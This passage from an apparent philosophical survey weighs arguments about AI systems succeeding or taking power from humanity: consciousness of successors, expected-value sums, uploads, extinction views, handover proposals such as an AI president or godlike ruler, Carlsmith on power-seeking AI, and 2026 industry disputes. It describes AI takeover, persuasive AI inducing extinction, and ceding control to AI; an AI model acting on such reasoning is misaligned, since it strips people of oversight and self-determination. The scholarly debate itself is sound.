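One of Kulveit's counter-arguments does bear on step (d). He accuses successionists of switching between two claims. When challenged, he says, they defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, which is hard to deny. Otherwise they write as if the successions likely to happen by default would be good. Shiller's paper supports only the first claim, because he assumes that the successors' designers can choose every trait and are in no hurry.

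## Whether artificial successors would make up for the loss of humans

Shiller's case for replacing humanity assumes that the artificial minds have every human quality that matters morally. Builders might fail to give machines those qualities and not know that they had failed. Even as the last human died, nobody watching a peaceful succession could tell whether the successors felt anything. If they felt nothing, no one would be left for whom the future could go well. So premise 4, that nothing about the replacements makes up for the loss, depends first on whether the successors feel anything.

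### Whether anyone would be there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a society full of economic and technological marvels in which no one is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". Being conscious here means having any experiences at all, as a person with toothache does and a thermostat presumably doesn't. Bostrom worries that ordinary competition could produce such a society if systems that feel nothing can do the same work more cheaply.

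Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, reasoning that only a conscious being would make much sense of them. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass, unless their training prevented it. Developers train these models on a great deal of what people have written about souls and dreams, so fluent answers are very weak evidence of consciousness.

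Other researchers look at how a system works instead of what it says. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. The same year, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that existing language models were conscious at under 10 per cent, and the chance of conscious successors within a decade at over 20 per cent. Both assessments predate current models. A newer model might have more of the listed features, but only people who accept the theories behind the list will take that as evidence of consciousness.

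In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that conscious machines are likely even if nobody sets out to build them. Many people regard both octopuses and humans as conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system handles information, not by what the system is made of. In global workspace theory, for instance, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could presumably do that too.

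The example of the octopus doesn't show that silicon could support consciousness, because octopuses have living nerve cells, as people do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli is not yet convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness people have. Nobody can currently disprove his view or Barnett's.

### What the successors would want

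Conscious successors might still spend eternity on something that nobody else would care about, such as making paperclips. This leaves Barnett fairly unconcerned. He imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work, and doesn't see why wanting a paperclip is much less worthy than wanting a luxury wristwatch. He also doubts that real systems would turn out so strange, since developers train them largely on human data. He thinks that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it. His reasons are that few humans are trying to fill the universe with happy beings, and that people breed other conscious creatures mostly for food.

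The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more wary. In a 2018 post (analysed in a later essay, *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*), he asks when an AI that doesn't share human preferences would still be a good successor. He says many people expect to be happy for their AI descendants whatever they do, because they picture them as children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations, with an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

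Barnett answers that an automated PepsiCo could be conscious too. But a successor's preferences would affect far more than its own well-being, because they would determine what it builds. A profit-seeking system might create trillions of conscious workers and have no reason to make their lives good. Evolution seems to have produced pain because it is an effective way to steer animals, and a system that didn't care about suffering could use pain to steer its workers. So if the successors were conscious, their future would matter, but it could be dreadful.

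Christiano gives an example of how people might find a good successor. They would simulate the evolution of an intelligent species, study how its members behaved, and hand over the world only if those members seemed likely to treat another civilisation decently in the same position. He calls this strategy implausible, but it rightly has people learn what their successors are like before they step aside.

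### A sum that favours succession

Suppose the survival of humanity counts as 1. There is a 30 per cent chance that the successors are conscious, in which case their future is worth 5, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The expected value of succession is then

0.30 × 5 = 1.5

and humanity ought to go. If the chance of consciousness is only 10 per cent, succession scores 0.5 and humanity ought to stay. The two options break even at 20 per cent. Chalmers's two estimates fall on either side of that figure, so on these values a person could accept his judgement and favour succession by next decade's machines but not by the chatbots of 2023.

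Even if one accepts this kind of calculation, the result is fragile because it assumes that conscious successors flourish. If a third of the conscious futures were as bad as the others are good, the score would be 0.20 × 5 − 0.10 × 5, which is 0.5 again. The figure of 5 is also invented, and people who allow very large figures can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-thousand chance of conscious successors worth 5,000 scores 5, which is higher than the original example even though the successors would almost certainly feel nothing.

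People also do not need to decide now. They may be able to wait, find out whether the machines are conscious, and step aside only if the machines are.

| Chance that successors are conscious | Step aside now | Find out first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Finding out first whether the machines feel anything does better in every row, because if they feel nothing, humanity is still there and still counts as 1. Waiting would have some drawbacks, and the question might prove unanswerable, but that would be a poor reason to take an irreversible gamble on the answer. So although the arithmetic seems to favour succession, it supports researching consciousness first.

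Critics' deeper objection is that the calculation gives very little weight to killing everyone alive, a problem that better estimates would not fix. If those violent deaths subtract 0.1 from the score, because eight billion lives are few compared with all those the future could hold, then violent displacement by successors with a 30 per cent chance of being conscious scores 1.4, which is still better than human survival. Even 0.1 is too large a deduction on this reasoning, because Bostrom has estimated that the universe could support at least 10^58 digital lives, and eight billion is a negligible fraction of that.

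Most people take this as proof that something is missing from the sum. A surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others, because the patient has a claim not to be killed that benefits to other people don't override. Shiller forbids killing too, so he uses the sum only to decide whether people should peacefully give way to artificial successors.

Jan Narveson holds that people ought to make existing people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. Artificial minds that never exist miss nothing, so on his view their possible happiness gives no one a reason to create them. But this view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong for the country in Shiller's example to burn its coal, since the people harmed would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who thinks burning the coal is wrong gives some weight to the quality of merely possible lives, though not necessarily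 enough to outweigh everything that existing people care about.

### Whether the successors could be humanity

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe allow that artificial minds could continue humanity. If they did, a peaceful succession would be more like one generation replacing another than like an extinction, and there would be less loss to make up for.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns tests definitions of the word against imagined disasters. In one, a man and a woman survive a catastrophe and can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone's life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives all three, yet she suspects most people would feel that humanity had ended, so the word must refer to more than a species. It might refer to what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and caring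 for one another. But then machines that did the same things would be humanity, and nobody would need to worry about people disappearing.

Finneron-Burns avoids this by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She includes bodies because, like Bernard Williams, she thinks people care about their kinship with other humans.

Under this definition, the few survivors of violent displacement would not count as humanity. It is less clear whether humanity would survive comfortable dependence. In one version of Finneron-Burns's second example, people rely on technology until they lose their intelligence, and humanity would then have ended even with billions of well-fed people still alive. In both peaceful and empty succession, humanity ends with the last human. Finneron-Burns concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for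 humans to go extinct. This does not follow from the definition, which can establish only that the machines are not humanity. Dogs are not humanity either, but a world with happy dogs is better than a world with nothing.

Her third case also fits poorly with ordinary speech. If a tyrant made all eight billion people miserable, most of us would say that humanity was suffering, and the sufferers might resent being told that it was extinct. Sauchelli objects to the kinship argument instead. He says that people's concern for human bodies should guide policy only if they have a good reason for it.

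Sauchelli starts with the question of what "we" are. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism, while supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind, held together over time by such things as memory, character and intention. If a surgeon moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had moved, as the psychological approach implies, even though most of the organism had stayed behind.

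The two theories have different implications for succession. For an animalist, no computer can be one of us, so a computer takeover that destroyed *Homo sapiens* would be our extinction, however appealing the computers were. An animalist could extend "us" to later species descended from ours, but not to machines. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on whether minds require living tissue. If they do, ordinary AI systems are excluded. If the right organisation of mental states is enough, some AI systems might count as what Sauchelli calls our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

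One of his examples raises a difficulty for animalists. In it, the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts. They keep their memories and friendships, and centuries later some of them choose to grow biological bodies again. An animalist would have to say that humanity died out in the meantime, whereas many people who worry about extinction would say that it narrowly survived.

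### Uploaded minds

An upload is a human mind copied from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. It is a harder case than an AI system trained from scratch, because it remembers a human childhood and would probably still go by its old name. Finneron-Burns doesn't count uploads as humanity. A psychological theorist might count all of them, and could say that no one had died in a world where everyone had uploaded.

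Copying is a problem for that description. If the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, there are then two people with the same memories, the original and the upload. The upload's existence would not reassure the original if she were about to be killed. If the upload isn't her while she is alive, it is hard to see how killing her would turn it into her. Some philosophers reply that being the same person is not what matters, and that having someone carry on her memories and plans is about as good as surviving.

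Uploads could also lack consciousness. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler considers two respectable assumptions: that we are our psychological connections, and that a system can have beliefs, desires and memories without feeling anything. Together they imply that people could survive as machines with no experience. Their lives might even go well in some ways, if satisfying desires or gaining knowledge is good whether or not anybody feels it. Erler doesn't find this persuasive. He asks how many people would want extra years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would consciously read.

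An unconscious upload would insist that it was conscious, because a faithful copy says what the original would have said. The last humans might therefore upload themselves willingly after millions of earlier uploads, none of them conscious, reported that they were satisfied. Unconscious successors could replace humanity this way without anyone lying or making threats.

### What extinction takes away

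Torres sorts views about human extinction by separating the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing. On the first view, extinction is bad only insofar as dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short, and the absence of humans afterwards is neither good nor bad. On the second, that absence is a further loss. On the third, it is an improvement, either because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Torres leans towards the first view, with qualifications.

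Torres used the scheme to examine extinction caused by a superintelligence. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that it is unclear why these should be the three main positions. One reason is that if two states can be compared at all, one must be worse than, better than or equal to the other. The three views apply to the five test cases as follows.

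| Test case | Only the dying can be bad | Absence is a further loss | Absence is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent displacement | Terrible, because of the killing | Terrible, and far worse if the survivors never recover | Terrible, with an improvement only after the last survivor dies |
| Pricing out | Terrible, because of hunger and early death | The same, with a further loss if everyone dies | Terrible while it lasts, better afterwards if everyone dies |
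| Comfortable dependence | No extinction to object to | No extinction, though some of the same things may be lost | A disappointment, since humans carry on |
| Peaceful succession | Nothing bad | Bad, unless the successors make up for the loss | Good as regards humans, but the machines may suffer instead |
| Empty succession | Nothing bad | Very bad | Possibly the best of the five |

Hardly anyone defends the first two cases. Even people who would welcome the end of humanity mostly insist that it be voluntary. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children and opposes anything that would hurt those already alive. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for wiping out humanity with engineered diseases.

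If human extinction can be bad only because people die, it makes no difference whether the machines that replace them feel anything, because there is no further loss for the machines to make up for. A pessimist about existence might prefer machines that feel nothing. David Benatar, for example, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, should find a planet of contented machines harder to approve of than a planet of unfeeling ones. So premise 4 matters mainly to people who hold the second view.

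People who think human extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves can disagree about what that further loss is. Some think it is the loss of future well-being. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population, with lifetimes of 100 years. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent, because killing everyone would also end humanity's whole future. On this view, artificial successors could make up for the loss only if they were conscious and had good lives.

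Others regret that extinction would leave human projects unfinished, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe. Unfeeling machines might complete such a theory, though it is debatable whether anyone has understood a theory that no one is aware of. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, feared that extinction would give the dead a second death, because nobody would remember them. Conscious successors could remember them, but unfeeling machines would only keep records that no one was aware of.

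Some people think humans matter because they may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. AI successors might also be able to do this. If people instead lived in comfortable dependence on AI systems, they would keep this ability but have nothing important left to decide, so part of what this view values could be lost while everyone was alive and well.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points to losses that are much harder to replace, such as singing, jokes, friendships and family celebrations. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Machines could have their own jokes, possibly better ones, but they could not have human family dinners. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that successors could make up for none of the loss. Successors with good lives could make up for much of the lost well-being and knowledge, and might add kinds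 of value that humans can't imagine, but they could not make up for the particular things people love. There is no obvious way to weigh those gains against this loss.

### What people now alive are owed

Someone killed in a takeover loses the rest of her life, however happy the machines that replace her are. Barnett agrees that extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone then alive would die. But he doesn't think this would be far worse than what will happen to them anyway, since without a cure for ageing they will all die within several decades. This understates the loss to young people, since an eight-year-old killed in a takeover might otherwise have lived another seventy years.

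His comparison usefully shows that delay could lose more lives than it saves. He imagines postponing a cure for ageing by a century to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die every year, mostly from diseases of old age, so a century's delay would mean several billion deaths that the cure could have prevented. Anyone who cares only about people already alive should refuse this trade, provided that AI would supply the cure. This is an argument for building AI that helps people, however, and it doesn't support successionism, because no humans would be left to benefit from the cure.

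Peaceful succession kills no one, and people choose it, but that leaves open who has to choose. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people were happy for humanity to end, eight million would still object, and the others have no obvious right to decide for them. The test case avoids this problem by letting each person decide only whether to have children. Extinction would then require almost everyone to keep choosing not to have children, for centuries. If the eight million objectors and their descendants had three children per couple, their numbers would grow by half in each generation and reach nearly eight billion after 17 generations, or about 500 years. Anyone who wanted to guarantee extinction would be tempted to intervene, and the succession would soon stop being peaceful.

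Persuasion is harder to classify than force. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, after which humans die out within about 120 years. If it used only good arguments, someone who thinks extinction is bad only when the process of dying out is bad would have no objection. But an AI system far better at persuasion than any human could presumably make bad arguments just as convincing, and its audience would struggle to notice. People might also have fewer children because they believed that the machines were conscious heirs. If the machines were not conscious, that consent would rest on a mistake, even if nobody had deceived them.

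Scheffler argues that the living have another stake in the future. *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects this news to make much of what people do seem pointless, such as looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop. He expects similar despair if everyone became infertile, even though no one would die early. These are conjectures about how people would react, but they are plausible, and even Benatar allows that life for the last generation might be bad enough to justify having a few more children to soften the decline.

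Whether artificial heirs would comfort the last humans probably depends on people's projects and how they felt about the machines. A physicist might be glad to leave her problem to a successor who could solve it. A cancer researcher would have no patients left to help, and a poet in a small language might not want to be read by a machine that knew every language equally well. Unfeeling machines would provide as much comfort as conscious ones, as long as nobody knew they were unfeeling. The last generation could therefore die equally content in a peaceful succession or an empty one, though their contentment would be justified only in the peaceful one.

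### Successors as a last resort

The case for artificial successors is easiest to accept if humanity is doomed anyway, which is the only situation in which Lavazza and Vilaça would turn to them. The threat would have to be slow, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to prepare. People would build humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular individuals, including their voices, tastes, knowledge and affections, though designers could leave out antisocial tendencies. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother arranges for a robot to replace her sick daughter.

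Lavazza and Vilaça would create the robots even if they were not conscious. Such robots could still behave morally, for instance by accepting damage to protect one another, and might one day restart life from chemicals and steer it towards beings that could feel. The Earth would therefore keep part of its value and might recover the rest. They suggest that an algorithm might choose which people to copy, since there would not be enough robots for everyone. But somebody would first have to decide what the algorithm should look for, and most of the disagreement would be about that decision.

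Erler replies that the proposal would mean giving up on humanity too soon, and that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, including extinction by AI. The plan is especially weak against a rogue superintelligence, which could also interfere with the successors. If people had a network of friendly AI systems strong enough to prevent that interference, they could presumably use it to stop the superintelligence from killing everyone.

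He accepts that it might still be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, but he doubts that a world without feeling would be much worth saving. He pictures a planet of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, each making new advances in its own field with no conscious observer to notice. If that seems worth little, artificial successors are a useful backup only if they can feel. And if people do know how to build machines that feel and live well, they have something better than a backup, which is also why the proposal worries people who fear that someone might replace humans before a catastrophe makes it necessary.

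Torres has linked Lavazza and Vilaça's work with "digital eugenics", Torres's term for the wish to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça objects that he and Lavazza never wanted that, and he is right, because preparing for the loss of humans doesn't mean trying to bring it about.

### Reserving a share for humans

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that preserving humanity would mean giving up only a small part of the best possible future. He imagined that the morally best use of matter was to turn all of it, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. As a compromise, he suggested setting aside a small reserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years, and using the other galaxies, about a hundred billion of them, to maximize pleasure.

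He and Carl Shulman later made a similar proposal about digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans out of the same resources. Such minds might receive 99.99 per cent of everything and humans the rest. Measured by total well-being, this is nearly as good as giving the digital minds everything. For most humans it might be nearly as good as keeping everything, because a ten-thousandth of an astronomically rich civilisation would still make them very rich. Someone unsure whether the machines' well-being counts for more than human life could therefore favour this split over giving everything to one side.

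A share as small as 0.01 per cent would be enough for humans only if the total were enormous. On Earth alone, 0.01 per cent of the land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Northern Ireland, which is too small for eight billion people. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use the rest of the solar system could leave people the whole planet and its sunlight while giving up very little.

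The dangerous period is before machines can use many resources beyond Earth, when people's farmland and electricity are still worth taking. Even afterwards, someone would have to guard any reserve set aside for people against machine lineages that gained by ignoring its boundary. People who couldn't guard it themselves would live there only as long as the machines chose to keep the agreement.

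## Whether it would be a catastrophe or a transformation

Someone can accept that AI systems would take most of the world's income and power without calling it a catastrophe. Defenders of this view argue that people would get used to even this enormous change, as they got used to farming and factories. They also compare it to children replacing their parents, and suggest that aligned AI might govern people better than people govern themselves.

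### The size of a change and its value

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone divide the idea into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one area of life, such as warfare or education, in a way that is practically irreversible. "Transformative" AI does so for most important aspects of life, and "radically transformative" AI does so on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

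These definitions measure how large and lasting a change is, so machines that cured every disease could meet them, as could machines that killed everyone. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use "transformative" in the same way in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. They describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many or nearly all human tasks without being transformative enough to reshape human civilisation or end it. The end of civilisation therefore counts as a very large transformation. Supporters of the replacement doctrine doubt that the change would be that large, whereas the critics in this section accept its size but doubt that it would be bad.

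One event can be both a transformation and a catastrophe. After gold was discovered in California in 1848, San Francisco grew from about 1,000 people to about 25,000 within two years. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that the Native Californian population fell from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000 between 1846 and 1870, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killing. The gold rush was transformative, but describing it only that way omits this loss. So anyone who argues that AI would be a transformation and not a catastrophe still has to show that the harm would be small, temporary or outweighed.

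### Farming and industry

Farming ended most foraging, and industry ended most handloom weaving, but few people call either change a global catastrophe. Hardly anyone would reverse them, and most people now alive would not exist without them, since foraging probably never supported more than about ten million people.

Skeletons from many regions show that early farmers were often shorter than the foragers before them and had worse teeth. Brace and colleagues (2019) analysed ancient DNA from Britain and found that farmers of continental descent largely replaced the local hunter-gatherers after about 4000 BC. Nobody knows how much of this was due to violence and how much to differences in birth rates. Either way, the farmers out-competed Britain's foragers, and people today don't mourn those foragers, partly because almost everyone is descended from farmers.

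Workers eventually gained from industrialization, but it took decades. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Many weavers who lost their living in the 1820s died before these later gains.

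Workers had some leverage throughout the industrial revolution because factories and armies needed them. People would lose this leverage in gradual disempowerment. That period is therefore good evidence that people can gain from an upheaval while its winners still need them, but we can't infer much from it about one whose winners don't.

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably answer that English weavers had no vote and no welfare state, whereas many people today would enter an AI transition with both. A government could start sharing the gains in the first year instead of the sixtieth. This advantage lasts for as long as voters can make the government share the gains.

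Native Californians are a grimmer comparison, because the settlers mostly wanted the land, water and gold where Native people lived. Settlers also forced many Native people to work, so being useful did not guarantee safety. Native people could not vote, and an 1850 law barred courts from convicting a white man on their testimony. In 1851 the state's governor told the legislature to expect a war of extermination to continue until Native people were extinct. This resembles pricing out because stronger newcomers had what they considered better uses for land and water that others needed to live, although the settlers also used a great deal of violence.

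This comparison is also limited, because people are still deciding what AI systems to build, whereas Native Californians had no say in what the settlers were like or whether they came. The settlers also brought diseases to which Native Californians had little resistance. Neither history is enough to predict how an AI transition would go, but both suggest that a great change is much safer for people who can bargain, vote and go to court while it happens.

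### Descendants with other values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares AI systems to children. He argues that every generation gives way to descendants who don't share all of its values. A medieval villager would be appalled by modern views of religion and marriage. Even without AI, our distant descendants would probably seem as strange to us as we would to that villager. AI systems learn from what people have written and would carry much of human culture with them, so Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In his view, anyone who would stop machines from inheriting the world because their values may differ from ours should explain why they would not also stop their own great-grandchildren from adopting different values.

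This is a good argument against insisting that the future must share our values, but a poor defence of out-competition, because children don't usually take their parents' livelihood. They depend on their parents for about twenty years, learn from them, and take over jobs and houses as the older generation retires or dies. They also need the same air and food as their parents, so the old can live in a world arranged to suit the young. If a generation priced its parents out of food, nobody would excuse it by saying that the young always replace the old.

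Children also inherit through people who chose to raise them. Hanson could reply that people choose to build and train AI systems too, and that many children were unplanned. But billions of parents with very different ideas of a good life raise the next generation of humans, while a few companies train the leading AI systems. Most people have no more say in that training than in how a stranger raises her children, although the stranger's children will not take over everyone else's work.

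AI generations could also succeed one another much faster than human ones. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the values of the one before. After a century, or four human generations, 81 per cent would remain. If developers replaced their models twice a year, a century would contain 200 AI generations, and only about one part in 28,000 would remain. But copying can preserve values more faithfully than upbringing. If each AI generation kept 99.9 per cent, about 82 per cent would remain after a century, slightly more than in the human case. How far AI values would drift therefore depends on how reliably developers can pass them from one model to the next, and the analogy with children can't show that developers will succeed.

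Hanson's argument works best for peaceful succession, in which the successors don't force anyone out. Whether they would then make up for the loss of humans is a separate question. The argument does not excuse displacing people violently or pricing them out of what they need to survive, because those who die would still have had lives to live.

### The case for handover

People could lose control to AI systems but keep their lives and wealth. The essayist Scott Alexander defended this prospect in October 2026. He distinguishes handover, which is meant to serve people's interests, from successionism, in which AI systems take over at humans' expense. He thinks succession is exactly what AI safety should prevent, but he finds handover plausible.

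Whether rule by machines would be a catastrophe depends largely on what one thinks a government is for. If a state exists to express the life of a nation, rule by machines is humiliating however well they rule. Alexander prefers the liberal view that a state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals, by providing things like public order and redistribution. People would accept robot refuse collectors if they were safer and cleaner than human ones, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

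But a town that is unhappy with its waste contractor can hire another. The contractor is a servant largely because the town can dismiss it. If a provider commanded the police and the town could never dismiss it, the town would have to rely on its good will, even if it were still called a service provider.

Alexander offers five proposals, from the most modest to the most radical. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives their names: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

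*Kemalist AI* responds to a danger that opponents of handover also take seriously, that a ruler with a robot army would no longer need people's support. Whoever commands the machines can use them to stage a coup, whether that is the president alone or several officials who must agree. Alexander considers requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would set this up. He proposes giving the AI soldiers a commitment to democracy itself, so that they would refuse to help anyone overthrow it. He points out that democracies already rely on what their soldiers believe.

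The name comes from Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, whose army long regarded itself as the guardian of his legacy. The army's record is a warning, because it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the 1960 coup the new rulers hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. A guardian of democracy has to decide when democracy is in danger, and it may conclude that the voters are the threat. Human soldiers also disagree with each other, retire, and have relatives among the protesters, whereas a million copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day. The proposal is still serious, because critics who reject it have to say whom the robot soldiers should obey instead.

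In *President Claude*, an amendment to the American constitution lets an AI system run for president. Alexander imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude that cannot lie, has no wants of its own, and has policies closer to the reader's than any human candidate's. He thinks anyone who wants competent and decent leaders should find it hard not to vote for it.

If the AI president had to face another election and obey the courts, voters would have an unusually good official whom they could later dismiss. Full handover begins when voters can no longer dismiss it, or when they know what the government is doing only from the government's own account. Alexander also stipulates that the candidate is perfectly aligned. He expects readers to resist this, and he is right that such a system isn't impossible. But real voters would have to judge the candidate's alignment from evidence, and they couldn't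 rely on its campaign, because a candidate that only seemed perfectly aligned would campaign the same way.

The most radical proposal, *God*, removes even the election. In a passage Teslo quotes, Alexander suggests that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they might ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that people could establish that it was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She objects that people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, and that even the hopeful accounts barely explain how people would still be useful to one another.

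Even someone who cares about welfare but not self-determination has a reason to want people to be able to replace an AI government. Suppose such a government has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning bad, for example because of a flawed update. It would have a 63 per cent chance of turning bad at some point in 1,000 years. People should expect about 370 bad years in that time if they could never replace it, but about ten if they could replace it after ten bad years.

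The figures are invented. Keeping the option of reversing the handover is also risky, because whatever lets voters remove the AI government might also let a demagogue remove it. Some advocates of handover want to put control out of reach for this reason. People who trust human institutions more than anyone's ability to verify an AI system will want to keep the option, but those who fear human tyrants more may not.

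### Choosing to give up power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws the line between acceptable and catastrophic losses of power by asking whether people chose them. The final premise of his argument is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. (He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, through AI systems seeking power, at about 5 per cent, and raised this to over 10 per cent a year later.)

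He grants that people could lose power without much harm if the systems that took it went on to create a good future. But he doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to bring good aims, just as it wouldn't make a system programmed to lose at chess try to win. There may be other grounds for optimism, such as the systems' own happiness, but he thinks it unwise to count on powerful systems being nice to people who can no longer stop them.

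Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over machines. AI systems might one day have a just claim to political rights, and sharing power with them may be the right path. But he wants people to take that path on purpose, "with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". He thinks people still barely know how to tell which AI systems deserve moral concern, so they cannot yet make that choice well.

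This is a good reason to worry about comfortable dependence even if no AI system ever seizes anything. A society that drifted into it through thousands of small delegations would not have chosen it in Carlsmith's sense. A deliberate handover would meet part of his condition, but "full knowledge" is a demanding standard, and a company's employees can't meet it on behalf of everyone else. Carlsmith also says little about permanence when the choice is deliberate. Even an informed vote would bind people not yet born, and after about a century hardly any of the voters would still be alive.

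### Whether there is any alternative

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks that, if superintelligence arrives, the alternatives proposed by critics of handover are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he allows is not building superintelligent AI at all. Competitive pressure to delegate is one reason to expect the other alternatives to be unstable. Another is that human supervisors would have to rely on other AI systems to report what the supervised ones were doing. He thinks most laboratories have no real plan beyond hoping to work one out later with the help of wiser AI.

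If Mowshowitz is right, handover may be the best remaining option for people who have already built superintelligence. That would not make handover good, and his argument gives people a strong reason to postpone reaching that point. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a related point in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball believes the industry has quietly accepted that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said this is because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture the following month, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view.

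At the end of November his employer, OpenAI, said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its own future by building it. The company proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, on the ground that something vastly beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. Thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

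OpenAI here disagrees directly with Alexander by rejecting the idea that good intentions in the machine are enough. But the statement gives no figure for how far is too far. OpenAI also complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and says that cautious developers need shared standards to avoid falling behind. This is close to Mowshowitz's point about instability, since one company's restraint would not last long if others kept going.

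### The argument among the laboratories

The dispute became public in November 2026. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he called for technology that gives all humans more agency, and said this would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

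Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many in the industry saw such remarks as aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

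Amodei called the charge absurd the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He has "mixed" views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thinks some automation may need limits, including the use of AI to build its own successors.

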